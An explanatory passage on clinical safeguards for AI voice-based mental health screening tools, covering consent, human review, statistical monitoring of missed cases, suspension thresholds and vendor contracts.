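The most important safeguard is having staff to respond, because a flag helps only if someone acts on it. Before using a tool, a clinic should decide who receives each alert, how quickly they must respond and what happens at night. If a tool analyses calls only while a clinician is present, that clinician can respond. When an app scores a voice diary at two in the morning, there may be nobody available, and a service that alerts relatives relies on people with no training.

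People have to consent before they are recorded, and the request has to mention mental health. Canary's model card calls for clinicians to obtain informed consent, which is better than relying on a general notice about recorded calls. Parents may need more than a form, since some experts told the *Enquirer* they doubted that parents who agreed to Clairity fully understood its risks. Being asked may also raise worries about recording. Axios' *New AI tools are helping doctors screen for mental health conditions* (2023) reports that Limbic, another screening company, rejected speech analysis partly because such worries might put people off seeking treatment. People who hide their symptoms may be especially likely to refuse consent.

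An opt-out is weaker than consent because many people never notice it. It is still useful for patients who change their minds, provided they get the same care and another way to be assessed. It protects employees poorly if a manager can see who has opted out.

Vendors mention human review more often than any other safeguard, but it can easily become a formality. One remedy is for clinicians to record their own impression before they see the score. The clinic can then count how often the score changed a decision, check whether those changes were right, and see whether clinicians tend to accept low-risk results and dismiss high-risk ones.

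Monitoring has to include people the tool cleared, or the clinic will never learn about the cases it missed. Kintsugi Voice has an estimated sensitivity of 0.65 and specificity of 0.67 when compared with a diagnosis. At 8% prevalence, about 4.3% of the people cleared by a tool with that accuracy are depressed. If the tool stopped working altogether, the figure would be 8%. A clinic that interviewed a random 300 of the people cleared could expect to find 13 depressed people if the tool was performing as estimated and 24 if it had stopped working.

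The clinic can use that comparison to decide when to suspend the tool. If it does so on finding 19 or more, it will catch a useless tool nearly 90% of the time and suspend a working one about 7% of the time. The clinic should set this threshold before the first interview, start again after every software update and, if the numbers are large enough, check men and women separately.

Somebody at the clinic also needs the authority to stop using the tool. Hamilton County Juvenile Court in Ohio used Clarigent's Clairity tool for two years before ending its contract, citing technical faults rather than missed or mistaken cases. Clarigent's website and main phone line later stopped working, and its executives didn't return reporters' calls. A contract should therefore let the clinic leave without a penalty and specify who deletes the recordings if the vendor closes.
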